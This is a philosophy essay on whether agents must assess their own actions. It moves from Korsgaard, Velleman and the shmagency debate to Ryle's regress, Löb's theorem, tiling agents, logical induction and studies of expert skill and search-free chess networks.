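A thing can have a constitutive standard without applying it. A leaking house, for example, does not assess itself. A builder is a better model for an agent. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* explains that nobody can try to build a house without trying to build something that gives shelter. But a builder could aim at shelter, finish the job and leave without ever learning whether the roof kept out the rain. To show that agents must assess themselves, constitutivists therefore need a further argument that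 agents have to *apply* the standard of action. Korsgaard and J. David Velleman each offer one.

### Endorsing an impulse

Korsgaard's argument in *Self-constitution* (2009) starts from a difference between people and other animals. A rabbit that sees a fox runs because its instincts connect the sight with running. A person who sees a bear is aware of her fear and her urge to run, so she can step back and ask whether to act on it. Once she has asked, fear alone can't determine what she does, and she has to decide whether the danger is a reason to run. She can't avoid deciding by standing still, because she would be choosing to do that too.

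Korsgaard thinks that if the person treats the danger as a reason, she must accept that it would also be a reason in similar cases. Suppose she decides to follow her fear just this once, with no implications for any other occasion, even an identical one. Korsgaard calls this particularistic willing and argues that it is impossible, because nothing would distinguish her deciding to run from her fear simply causing her to run. She can stand apart from her impulses, as the one who chooses among them, only by acting on a principle that covers more than the present impulse. By choosing in this way she makes herself an agent, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution. Korsgaard also argues that the principle must be Kant's categorical imperative, but the claim about self-assessment doesn't depend on that.

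One difficulty for Korsgaard's view is that people often act without stepping back from their impulses. A cook reaching for the salt or a cyclist braking at a corner doesn't consider whether to endorse the impulse. Korsgaard could say that they endorse it by acting on it when they could have stopped. Endorsement would then be much like guidance in Frankfurt's example of the coasting driver, who counts as driving because he is ready to step in. A reflective agent would need the capacity to assess its impulses, but it could perform most of its actions without using that capacity.

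### Making sense to oneself

Velleman holds that action aims at being intelligible to the agent. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly realises he has no idea why, and stops to think. Velleman takes this as a sign that people want to understand what they are doing. They normally don't notice this desire, he thinks, because they tend to do what they already expect of themselves and can explain. On his account, a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense. Ferrero notes that Velleman, in his work up to 2004, placed this aim below the level of the whole person. The walker therefore needn't ask himself anything until he can no longer explain what he is doing.

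Intelligibility is a lenient standard. A man who cleans his kitchen whenever his tax return is due may understand that he cleans when he is anxious, and this will still make sense to him when he misses the deadline. Velleman could reply that doing the tax return would make even more sense, because the man also wants to stay out of debt. But this depends on what the man happens to want, and someone who thought of himself as hopeless with money might find the missed deadline in character.

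### What the agent has to judge

Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor also tie a certain kind of agency to self-evaluation, though neither derives morality from it. Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" concerns second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand her patients better, without wanting the craving to move her to take it. To be a person, in Frankfurt's sense, one also needs second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to move one to act.

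Frankfurt compares two addicts who both crave a drug and also want to abstain. One wants to act on his desire to abstain, and feels defeated when he gives in to the craving. The other doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, although he may reason very well about how to get the drug.

Taylor argued in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) that Frankfurt had left out an important distinction. Someone who turns down a cake because it would spoil his dinner is comparing two things he would enjoy, and with a bigger appetite he could have both. Taylor calls this weak evaluation. In strong evaluation, a person judges the worth of the desire itself, in terms such as "cowardly" or "generous". A soldier does this when he rejects his wish to run away because it is cowardly, rather than because it clashes with his other plans.

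Taylor did not think that better calculation would turn a weak evaluator into a strong one. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes his description of a view he doubted, that what matters in human evaluation is "the clarity and complexity of the computation".

Suppose Ruth owes her brother an apology and feels an urge to put off phoning him. Frankfurt would ask whether she wants to act on that urge, and Taylor would ask whether she sees it as cowardly. Korsgaard would ask whether the unpleasantness of the call is a reason not to make it, one she could accept in every similar case. Velleman would ask whether putting off the call would make sense given what she knows about herself. Frankfurt and Taylor ask her to assess her motives, and Korsgaard her reasons. Velleman asks her to assess an action she is considering, but only by whether she could explain it.

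Suppose that Ruth makes the call, from a motive she endorses and for a good reason, but phrases the apology so badly that she hurts her brother more, and she hangs up thinking it went well. None of these accounts gives us a reason to deny that she acted. Korsgaard comes closest to requiring an assessment of performance, because she counts efficacy among the standards of action, which makes the failed apology defective *as an action*. But the apology is still an action, whether or not Ruth notices the defect.

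### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) is the best-known objection to constitutivism. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", "a nonagent who is very similar to agents" but lacks whatever aim is constitutive of agency. The shmagent is told that it can't act without trying to constitute itself, and it asks why it should care about acting. It is happy with "shmactions", which resemble actions but lack the aim.

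Enoch compares agency with chess. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein, 2015) illustrates the comparison with a player in a building about to collapse. The correct chess move may be to advance her rook, but she should leave. The standards of chess give her reasons only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks that the standards of agency likewise settle what someone should do only if being an agent is worth her while, and that a theory of what agency is cannot show that it is.

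Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the widest jurisdiction, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to give it up are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection. A chess player can step outside chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but someone who asks whether agency is worthwhile is weighing reasons, and so is still exercising agency. This is true even of someone considering suicide. Ferrero concludes that a shmagent who really argues with us is already an agent. If a true shmagent happened to make the same sounds, those sounds would challenge us no more than a parrot's recitation would.

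Enoch anticipated this kind of reply and suggested that the shmagent might take part in agency under protest, like someone who goes through the motions of a chess game without trying to win. Ferrero answers that going through the motions of chess is itself something people do intentionally. So although someone can pretend to play chess without playing it, anyone who pretends to be an agent is already one.

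Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but he denies that agency is inescapable, since anyone can escape it by falling asleep. People do have to act to leave agency deliberately, but that doesn't make it inescapable. Silverstein can leave his office, even though he has to do something in it first.

Silverstein's own defence distinguishes two questions. The first is whether an agent should remain one, which can come up when choosing between a local and a general anaesthetic. An agent can answer this question by the standard of agency, and sometimes the answer will be no. If action aimed at pleasure, an agent might do better by that standard if they stopped pursuing pleasure for a while, because people often enjoy themselves more when they aren't trying to. The second question is whether a nonagent has a reason to become an agent. Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense, because only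 things that can act on reasons have reasons to act. Calling what rocks do "ractions" wouldn't give rocks reasons to do it. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* likewise holds that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent.

The disagreement is largely about whether something can have reasons that it could never reason its way to acting on. Enoch seems to think it can. Silverstein denies this, relying on an account in which to be a reason is just to be suitably related to the aim of action. If that account is true, there is no further answer to Enoch's question. But it is a substantial theory of reasons, and someone who doesn't already accept it can reasonably keep asking why the aim of action should matter so much.

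### What the objection leaves standing

This dispute is mostly about what people ought to do, and it weakens claims about what agency is much less. Enoch accepts his opponents' accounts of agency for the sake of argument and asks why anyone should care about agency so defined. A man who is told that his pergola lets in the rain can answer that he never wanted a house, but that doesn't show that houses needn't give shelter. Likewise, the shmagent's indifference to the standard of agency doesn't show that agents can do without it. The two kinds of claim are harder to separate in Korsgaard's work, since she thinks that a constitutive norm is both a description of a thing and a standard for how it ought to be. In a doctoral thesis, Berdini locates the crucial normative step of Korsgaard's argument within her account of agency.

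But Enoch's phrase "very similar to agents" does threaten accounts of what agency is. If a being could plan a holiday, keep its promises and argue about philosophy without ever trying to constitute itself, most of us would call it an agent and conclude that Korsgaard was wrong about agency. Silverstein replies that a being without the constitutive features of agency would not resemble an agent at all, just as a game with no board, no pieces and different rules would not resemble chess. He is right if those features explain the other things that agents do, but constitutivists have to show this.

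Ferrero recognises the problem. He says a shmagent of this kind is really proposing a rival conception of agency, and he doesn't try to settle which is right. His defence uses only a general concept of full-fledged intentional agency, that is, the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask others for theirs.

Ferrero's defence also doesn't show that agents must assess themselves. He argues that all reflective assessment is an exercise of agency, but it doesn't follow that all agency includes reflective assessment. Ferrero himself says that agency is "not necessarily self-reflective".

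### Children and squirrels

A three-year-old puts on her boots because she wants to jump in puddles. She does this for a reason in the ordinary sense, but she hasn't considered whether she wants that desire to move her. Frankfurt can accept this, because he counts very young children and animals as wantons and denies only that they are persons. Korsgaard can also accept that animals act, since she thinks an animal's instincts do for it what principles do for a person.

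Silverstein takes the stricter view that squirrels do things but never act for a reason. He admits this is controversial. Many philosophers think a suitable belief and desire are enough for acting for a reason, and the girl has both. Constitutivists can reply that they are describing a more demanding kind of agency. Their claim would then cover adults who reflect on what they do, but leave open whether a simpler agent must assess anything.

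If the girl has put her boots on the wrong feet, she may feel them pinch and swap them. She can therefore judge her performance, as Siti the orangutan did, well before she can judge her motives. Ferrero accepts that children become full agents gradually and says that this raises interesting questions for constitutivism. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't refute the view, since a house under construction also becomes a house gradually. But it would be odd to say that the girl did nothing for a reason until she was old enough to question her desires.

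### Huckleberry Finn's bad conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is wrong, because he has grown up thinking of Jim as someone's property. At one point he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two armed men stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck finds he can't tell them the truth. He says the man is white and leads them to suspect smallpox on board, so they keep away. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong.

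Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit for protecting Jim, even though he judges it to be wrong. During their time together, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him to protect Jim although he couldn't state it as a reason. On her reading, Huck responds to what makes the act right, rather than just happening to do the right thing because he is soft-hearted.

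If Arpaly is right, an action can be to an agent's credit even though he rejects it on reflection. This is awkward for Frankfurt, because Huck resembles the addict whose craving defeats him, and for Korsgaard, whose agent makes an action her own by endorsing the principle behind it. Either could reply that Huck's stated judgement isn't his real view. Later in the book he tears up a letter that would have betrayed Jim and accepts that he will go to hell for it, which looks like a considered choice. But he makes no such choice in the canoe, and Arpaly thinks he deserves credit for what he does there too.

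Velleman's account has less trouble with Huck, who blames his conduct on a bad upbringing and so finds it intelligible.

Huck judges himself constantly, and while he lies to the men he adjusts his story to their reactions. He is much better at judging how well the lie is working than whether he should be telling it. The case counts against the idea that an action must pass the agent's own judgement, but it doesn't show that someone who could make no such judgements would be an agent.

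### The professor who has to leave

For Korsgaard, an agent unifies herself by acting on principles. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, argues that philosophers are wrong to make unity a condition of agency. His main target is Michael Bratman, who holds that a desire is fully a person's own if her long-term policies support treating it as a reason. On Bratman's view, these policies also help to make her the same person over time, because they persist.

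Millgram thinks human lives are less continuous than this. He calls people "serial hyperspecializers" because they master the standards of one occupation or way of life and may later have to leave it for another with different standards. According to Crowe (2018), in *Agency in search of a function*, Millgram's complaint is that philosophers have taken a model that works for parts of a life and applied it to the whole.

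Millgram's example is a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies are to follow his old supervisor's advice, to ignore outlandish rumours when making life choices and to keep politics out of career decisions. Then he loses the right to hold an academic job, and there are rumours about what is happening to people who have been taken away. His supervisor tells him that things are bound to improve. He ought to abandon his policies and flee, but none of them requires this. Bratman's account therefore can't explain how fleeing would be fully his own decision, although it would be a very good example of thinking for himself.

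Millgram says philosophers often respond by suggesting a further policy for emergencies. He answers that even if each emergency has a suitable policy, it doesn't follow that one policy suits them all. Nobody can think through unforeseeable circumstances in advance, so a policy meant to cover them would be foolish.

Korsgaard may have a better reply than Bratman, because she can say that the professor needs a principle when he chooses, but need not have held it for years. He would be constituting himself afresh. This reply preserves her requirement, but she would be granting much of what Millgram wants, since a person could then be unified at each moment of choice without being unified across his life. The example also makes self-assessment look *more* important, because the professor can leave in time only if he recognises that his whole way of judging his situation has failed him.

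In *Bounded Agency*, Millgram (2019) also rejects the search for an ideal agent. He describes agency as staying on course despite interference, and argues that no design achieves this everywhere. An agent driven by goals may not know what to do when its goals stop making sense, like a social climber after a revolution abolishes the aristocracy. An agent driven by plans does badly in a failed state, where planning is futile. An agent driven by feedback registers whether things are going well or badly and can choose new goals accordingly. But a drug that acts directly on its feelings can trap it in addiction, a danger that Millgram thinks agents driven only by goals or plans do not face.

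On this account, only some agents evaluate how things are going, and doing so can make an agent less able to stay on course. This contradicts the constitutive claim only if Millgram's definition of agency is right. Someone who thinks that staying on course already requires evaluation will say that Millgram has described three ways of evaluating.

Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, draws a different lesson from Millgram's doubts. He argues that agency does have a nature but is an essentially contested kind, like art. People who share the concept of art still disagree about what counts as art, and a new work can change the argument. Walden thinks this undermines traditional constitutivism but leaves room for another version. If he is right, philosophers can still give reasons for including self-assessment in agency, but they can't expect to settle the question by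 analysing the concept.

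## Whether self-assessment can be complete

Strong versions of the requirement that agents assess themselves may be impossible to meet. If so, either there are no agents or those versions are mistaken. One reason to think they are impossible to meet is a regress that Gilbert Ryle made famous, and another is a theorem about what a system of reasoning can prove about itself.

### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked the idea that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then carrying it out. On this view, which he called the "intellectualist legend", a chef has to recite his recipe to himself before he can cook. But people can also consider rules well or badly. A man about to save a drowning swimmer might foolishly call a cooking recipe to mind. On this view, to avoid that mistake he would first have to consider a rule about which rules to consider,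 and before that another rule, and so on. He would also need good sense to apply the right rule once he had it. Ryle remarks that a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general just by endorsing Clausewitz's strategic principles.

Ryle was writing about rules, but a similar argument works against self-assessment:

1. An agent must assess every action it performs.
2. Assessing is itself an action.
3. So the agent must also assess its assessing, assess that assessment, and so on without end.
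4. An agent must finish assessing an action before it begins the action.
5. So before doing anything, an agent would have to finish an endless series of assessments, and no action could begin.

Kornblith's worry about checking every belief has the same structure. Since people do act, at least one of the premises is false, and several could be.

Assessing need not be an action. When the typists' fingers slowed after an error they hadn't noticed, some process in them had apparently registered the error, but it would be strange to call that registering an action of theirs. If a process inside the agent can do the assessing, the requirement doesn't apply to that process and the series stops. This solution fits Velleman's view, which places the aim of action below the level of the whole person, better than it fits Korsgaard's. She wants the agent herself to endorse her impulse, and an endorsement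 that merely happened in her would be no more her own than the fear it was supposed to judge.

Assessment also need not come before the action. A cook can taste the soup after salting it. This lets actions begin, but the series of checks is still endless. Suppose that checking anything takes a tenth as long as doing it. An hour's work then needs six minutes of checking, 36 seconds of checking the checking, and so on. All the checks together would take only six minutes and forty seconds, but nobody can do infinitely many checks one after another.

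The best repair is to require only that an agent be *able* to assess its actions. A bookkeeper can recheck any entry in her ledger, and any of her rechecks, without ever having rechecked them all. Ryle's own view of skill is of this sort. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a circus seal may perform its tricks flawlessly, but he denies that either is intelligent, because intelligence requires applying criteria as well as satisfying them. A skilled performer is "ready to detect and correct lapses", and Ryle insists that a skill is a disposition and not an act, so having it doesn't add another act to the series. The philosopher behind the regress therefore accepted a modest version of the claim about self-assessment, though for intelligent performance and not for all action. (He still owes an account of what readiness is, as Frankfurt does for the driver who falls asleep.)

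Even with this repair, the agent's latest check is always unchecked. The agent might try to deal with all its checks at once by proving that its way of reasoning never leads to a false conclusion. The proof would cover every use of that reasoning, including the proof itself, so it might seem to leave nothing to check.

### Löb's theorem

Logicians study proof using formal systems, which have fixed axioms and rules. A proof in a formal system is a finite series of steps that a computer could check. A system that contains enough arithmetic can represent its own sentences and proofs as numbers, so it can prove things about what it can prove. Let S be such a system, and suppose it is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction.

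In 1955 Martin Löb showed that S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. S can prove this conditional for "2 + 2 = 4", for example, but it can also prove "2 + 2 = 4" itself, so the conditional adds nothing. If S could prove the conditional for "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it cannot even prove that it will never prove "0 = 1". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong deductive reasoner is inconsistent if it trusts that whatever it proves is true.

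Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if S proves L, then P", and suppose that S proves "if S proves P, then P".

- If S proves L, it can also prove *that* it proves L, since checking a proof is mechanical. Together these yield P. So if S proves L, S proves P.
- S can carry out this reasoning itself. Adding the supposition, it arrives at "if S proves L, then P".
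- But that sentence is L, so S has now proved L.
- S can verify that it has proved L, and P follows.

None of this is evidence that S is unreliable. A stronger system can prove that everything S proves is true, and mathematicians do this for ordinary arithmetic. But the stronger system can't prove the same of itself, so anyone who wants a proof of soundness for every system they use again faces an infinite regress.

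### An agent that cannot approve its own copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Agents "tile" if each approves of successors like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest construction, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action meets its goal.

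Suppose the stacking robot's controller works like this, and its goal is that no stack falls. It can install a successor that uses the same rule and the same system S to handle tomorrow's boxes. The controller can prove that the successor will place a box only if S proves that the stack will stand. To approve the successor, the controller must infer from this that the stack will in fact stand. Löb's theorem rules out that inference for placements the controller hasn't worked out itself. So the controller can't approve a successor that reasons as it does, and it can't approve its own decisions tomorrow if it treats them as a successor's.

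The controller could work out all of tomorrow's placements today and check each proof, but then the successor would have nothing left to decide. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take what they call the Vingean Principle from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Under this principle, a theory of trust has to allow for agents who can't predict what their successors will do.

Löb's theorem doesn't stop programmers from proving particular facts about programs, which they do routinely. If the successor has a limiter that keeps the arm below a certain speed, the controller may be able to prove that the arm will stay below it, whatever the successor proves about boxes. The obstacle affects only agents that accept nothing less than proof. A person who puts off a decision until tomorrow relies on her future reasoning without having proved that it is sound, and she doesn't usually think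 she needs to.

An agent that does insist on proof can give each successor a weaker system. Let S₁ be S₀ plus axioms stating that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same for S₁, and so on. An agent that uses S₁₀ can approve one that uses S₉, which can approve one that uses S₈. After ten replacements the agent uses S₀ and can't approve another successor this way. The method is also poorly suited to a machine that is supposed to improve itself, because each version can prove less than the one that built it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found more elaborate constructions that avoid the obstacle, but they thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzles.

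### Trust in degrees

A reasoner that uses probabilities is less restricted. In 2013 Paul Christiano and three colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, found what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem. Tarski had shown that no consistent system of this strength can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar's sentence, "this sentence is false".

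The probabilistic version of the liar paradox is the sentence G, "My probability for G is below 50%." A reasoner that knew its own probabilities exactly could not settle on one for G. At 30%, it would know that G is true and should be certain of it. At 50% or 70%, it would know that G is false and should give it a probability of zero. Christiano proposed letting the reasoner know its probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. It can then give G a probability of 50%, be certain that this figure is between 49.9% and 50.1%, and remain undecided about whether it is below 50%.

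The result shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* acknowledges. An outsider can correctly describe the reasoner as coherent and, in this approximate sense, accurate about its own probabilities. But *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* argues that the reasoner itself can't assign any positive probability to both being coherent and satisfying a reflection principle of this kind. Something like the old obstacle therefore returns when the reasoner has to believe this description of itself.

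*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that can be computed in principle. It works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Suppose a program must output 0, 1 or 2, and the prices for these outputs add up to $1.10. A trader can sell one share in each, pay out a dollar when the answer is known, and keep ten cents. In a logical inductor, no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profit at limited risk. Prices that kept adding up to $1.10 would allow such a profit, so their sum must approach one dollar.

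One consequence is a form of self-trust. Let Pₙ(A) be the probability that the reasoner gives to a statement A on day n, and let m be a later day. Then, roughly,

Pₙ(A | Pₘ(A) > p) ≳ p

where the sign ≳ allows for an error that vanishes as n grows. If the reasoner supposes that further thought will bring it to more than 90% confidence in A, then on that supposition it already gives A about 90% or more. It defers to its later self much as a patient defers to a doctor's second, more careful opinion. The supposition has to be slightly blurred, which is what *A Formal Approach* means by limited-precision access to later beliefs. Otherwise sentences like G would cause trouble again. Supposing that one will later give more than 50% to "I will later give this sentence less than 50%" is a reason to reject the sentence, not to defer.

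This is much more self-trust than Löb's theorem allows an agent that relies only on proofs, but the guarantee applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set all of a logical inductor's probabilities to zero on the 23rd day and it would still be a logical inductor. It would recover later, but the guarantee gives no reason to rely on it that day.

### Satisfied with oneself

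Logical induction is a theory of belief, but an agent also has to choose actions. Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of choice: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. An agent that chose its whole plan in a single calculation would have no reason to rewrite itself later. But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because the agent would have no later decisions to trust.

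An agent that makes one choice at a time may have good reason to distrust itself. In one example, somebody asks an agent to press either a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then offers the buttons again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red twice and miss the $10. An agent that foresaw this would benefit from modifying itself.

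Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such traps are absent and that each self-modification changes the response to only one situation. They then prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it knows only the rule by which it will choose and not what it will choose. The proof also assumes that the agent estimates its later choice to be at least as good as it would if it had already worked the choice out. They admit this is a strong assumption and compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated and unreviewed note, observes that if the estimate falls short by some amount, a self-modification can look better by at most that amount. It also claims that the shortfall averages out as the agent learns, though only under further conditions.

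The assumption sets a minimum for how highly the agent rates its later choices, but no maximum. An agent that overrates all of them can therefore satisfy it as well as an accurate one can. So the theorem describes when an agent is content to remain as it is, not whether it judges its own performance correctly.

### Keeping score

Much self-assessment requires far less than a proof of soundness. Suppose the stacking robot counts collapses and finds none in its last 1,000 stacks. If one stack in 333 collapsed on average, a run like that would happen only about 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the rate is lower, provided the stacks are independent, tomorrow's boxes resemble today's and the robot notices collapses. The robot hasn't checked that its counting is reliable, but the regress is a problem only if every check must itself be checked. Löb's theorem doesn't apply either, because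 a count of past successes isn't a proof that the robot's reasoning is sound.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average difference between a logical inductor's forecasts and the truth shrinks to zero over a series of statements if the truth about each statement becomes computable before the inductor forecasts the next one. Without such timely feedback, they show only that the average difference keeps coming back close to zero, and it may drift away in between.

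Recent programs that rewrite their own code rely on track records too. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. Practical systems instead try many modified versions and favour those that do best on software engineering tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that a version's test score can be a poor guide to how much its later modifications will improve it. They therefore judge a version by how well its descendants perform, an approach based on the biological idea of a clade, which is an ancestor and all its descendants.

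## Capable performance without self-assessment

A robot that counts its fallen stacks has a simple measure of its own reliability, but it might stack just as well without counting. On the practical reading of the claim, this stops being true as tasks become harder and more varied.

### Agency judged from outside

Daniel Dennett's account in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) doesn't mention self-assessment. To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. This works well for a chess computer, which will probably take an undefended queen. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires. A player who finds good moves without checking them is as predictable in this way as one who checks, so on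 this account she is just as much an agent.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition. Agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose an electrician swaps two wires, so that a thermostat's signal for heat turns on the air conditioning. The thermostat will keep cooling a cold room, so it is not an agent by this definition, but a device that learned to send the other signal would be.

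Something has to detect that the old actions no longer have the same effects, but it doesn't have to be part of the device. The manufacturer could notice the problem and rewrite the program. The rough definition leaves open whether the manufacturer is part of the system, and therefore whether the *system* has adapted.

In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe agents that themselves observe the effects of their actions and use these observations to adapt their policy. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* argues against judging agency by behaviour at all, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. It instead requires that a system's activity change the rules by which the system transforms its inputs. A trained neural network with fixed parameters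 would fail this condition, however well it performed. But the paper distinguishes such change from learning towards a goal, so a system could meet the condition without comparing its results with any standard.

None of these definitions shows how well an agent could perform without self-assessment. For that we need cases of skill.

### Experts who stop watching themselves

Hubert Dreyfus thought the best human performers no longer deliberately monitor what they do. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how beginners follow rules and competent performers choose plans, while experts see what to do and do it. As evidence, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The sums can't have left him much attention for checking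 his moves.

Dreyfus did think that experts respond to feedback, however. In later work, he described a tennis player who feels a tension when her swing departs from the best relation to the ball, and who moves to relieve it. She need not think about her swing or have a goal in mind. This tension is much like an error signal, so his experts may have a simple kind of self-monitoring even though they lack reflective judgement while they play.

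In 2002, Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and two colleagues tested whether attending to one's own movements harms performance. Experienced golfers putted more accurately when they listened for a particular tone than when they attended to their swing and said "stop" when they finished it. In a second experiment, soccer players dribbled a ball through a slalom course while either listening for a target word or keeping track of which side of the foot was touching the ball. Experienced players using their right foot, which was their better one, did better when they listened for the word. With their left foot they did better when they attended to the foot, and so did novices with either foot.

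This pattern suggests that attention to the details of a movement helps people until they have mastered it and then gets in the way. In an earlier experiment, Beilock and Carr gave novices a few hundred practice putts and then put them under pressure to do well. Most groups got worse, but people who had practised in front of a video camera did not. So the harm may come partly from attention that a performer isn't used to.

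Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, disputes the general lesson in *Thought in Action* (2016), arguing that experts often perform better when they think about what they are doing. She points out that experts don't normally track which side of the foot is touching the ball, so a task that makes them do it is weak evidence about the effects of the thinking they choose to do.

Even if Beilock and Carr are right about attention, their experiments barely test self-assessment. The experiments compare ways of directing attention during a stroke, and none of them prevents a player from knowing the result. A golfer who listens for a tone can still see where the ball stops and adjust her next putt. The skilled typists slowed down after errors they didn't notice, which also suggests that a performer can stop attending to her movements while some part of her goes on checking them.

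### A chess player without search

Software allows a cleaner test, because an engineer can leave out the checking. Strong chess programs usually search through many possible continuations and evaluate the resulting positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play without explicit search. They took positions from ten million games people had played online and had the chess program Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. That gave them about 15 billion scored moves, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed more than 24 years to score.

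Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. It hadn't memorised the answers, since only about 1% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data.

This network still evaluates its options, because it estimates a winning percentage for each legal move and plays the move with the highest one. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that only imitates. It was trained on Stockfish's preferred moves, without scores, and outputs a move directly. In a comparison of small networks, the version that scores moves solved 83.3% of the puzzles, compared with 65.7% for the imitator. It found Stockfish's preferred move in 63.0% of ordinary positions, compared with 56.7% for the imitator.

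Most of this difference may come from the amount of training data rather than from evaluation. A position has one preferred move but some thirty legal ones, so the version that scores moves had about thirty times as many examples to learn from. When Ruoss and colleagues trained both versions on the same amount of data, the results largely confirmed this. They also tested AlphaZero, an older program that learned by playing against itself and has one network for proposing moves and one for valuing positions. Its rating was 1777 when it played the proposed moves directly, 1992 when it chose moves by value, and 2470 with search. So evaluating options at run time helped AlphaZero, and examining their consequences helped it more, but the imitator shows that a system can play decent chess without doing either.

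Even the version that scores its moves does not assess its own performance. It predicts Stockfish's percentage estimate, and Stockfish is better than the network at finishing a won game. In a winning position, several moves may get the top score. The network then picks among them almost arbitrarily, and because it has no record of its earlier moves, it can start on one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn. In one game it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. Sometimes it draws or even loses from a position that it scores as almost certainly won. An accurate estimate of its own chances in such a position would be lower than the score it gives.

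For similar reasons, the network cannot detect that it is about to draw by repeating a position for the third time. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a check for repetitions. They also had Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when all of them looked certain to win. The rating of 2895 presumably includes this help. Training on Stockfish's evaluations enabled the network to choose strong moves in unfamiliar positions, but not to detect when it was making no progress.

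### What an agent's choices reveal

A theorem about more versatile agents seems to support the practical reading. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume that the agent can fully observe the state of its environment, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities governing what happens never change.

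The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose a tall box stays up 80% of the time when the stacking robot places it, and the robot is about to place ten of them. An experimenter lets the robot choose whether to raise a green flag or a red flag before it starts. If it raises the green flag, it succeeds if *at most* k of the ten boxes stay up. If it raises the red flag, it succeeds if *more than* k stay up.

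The robot should raise the red flag if k is 7, because the chance that more than seven stay up is about 68%, and the green flag if k is 8, because the chance that at most eight stay up is about 62%. An onlooker who sees the robot switch flags at eight can infer that a tall box stays up between 74% and 84% of the time, without looking inside the robot or watching it place a box. If the robot had a hundred boxes to place and switched at eighty, the range would shrink to between 79.4% and 80.4%.

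Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate δ. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of an outcome, P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, and n is the largest number of successive sub-goals that the agent can handle, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

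For example, if P is 80%, n is 101 and the agent does only half as well as the best possible agent, the estimate is off by at most 8 percentage points. The error shrinks as n grows, so an agent that can pursue very long goals must have an accurate model even if it fails often. But Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is only good at achieving immediate results. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to worlds the agent can only partly observe, and to less general agents.

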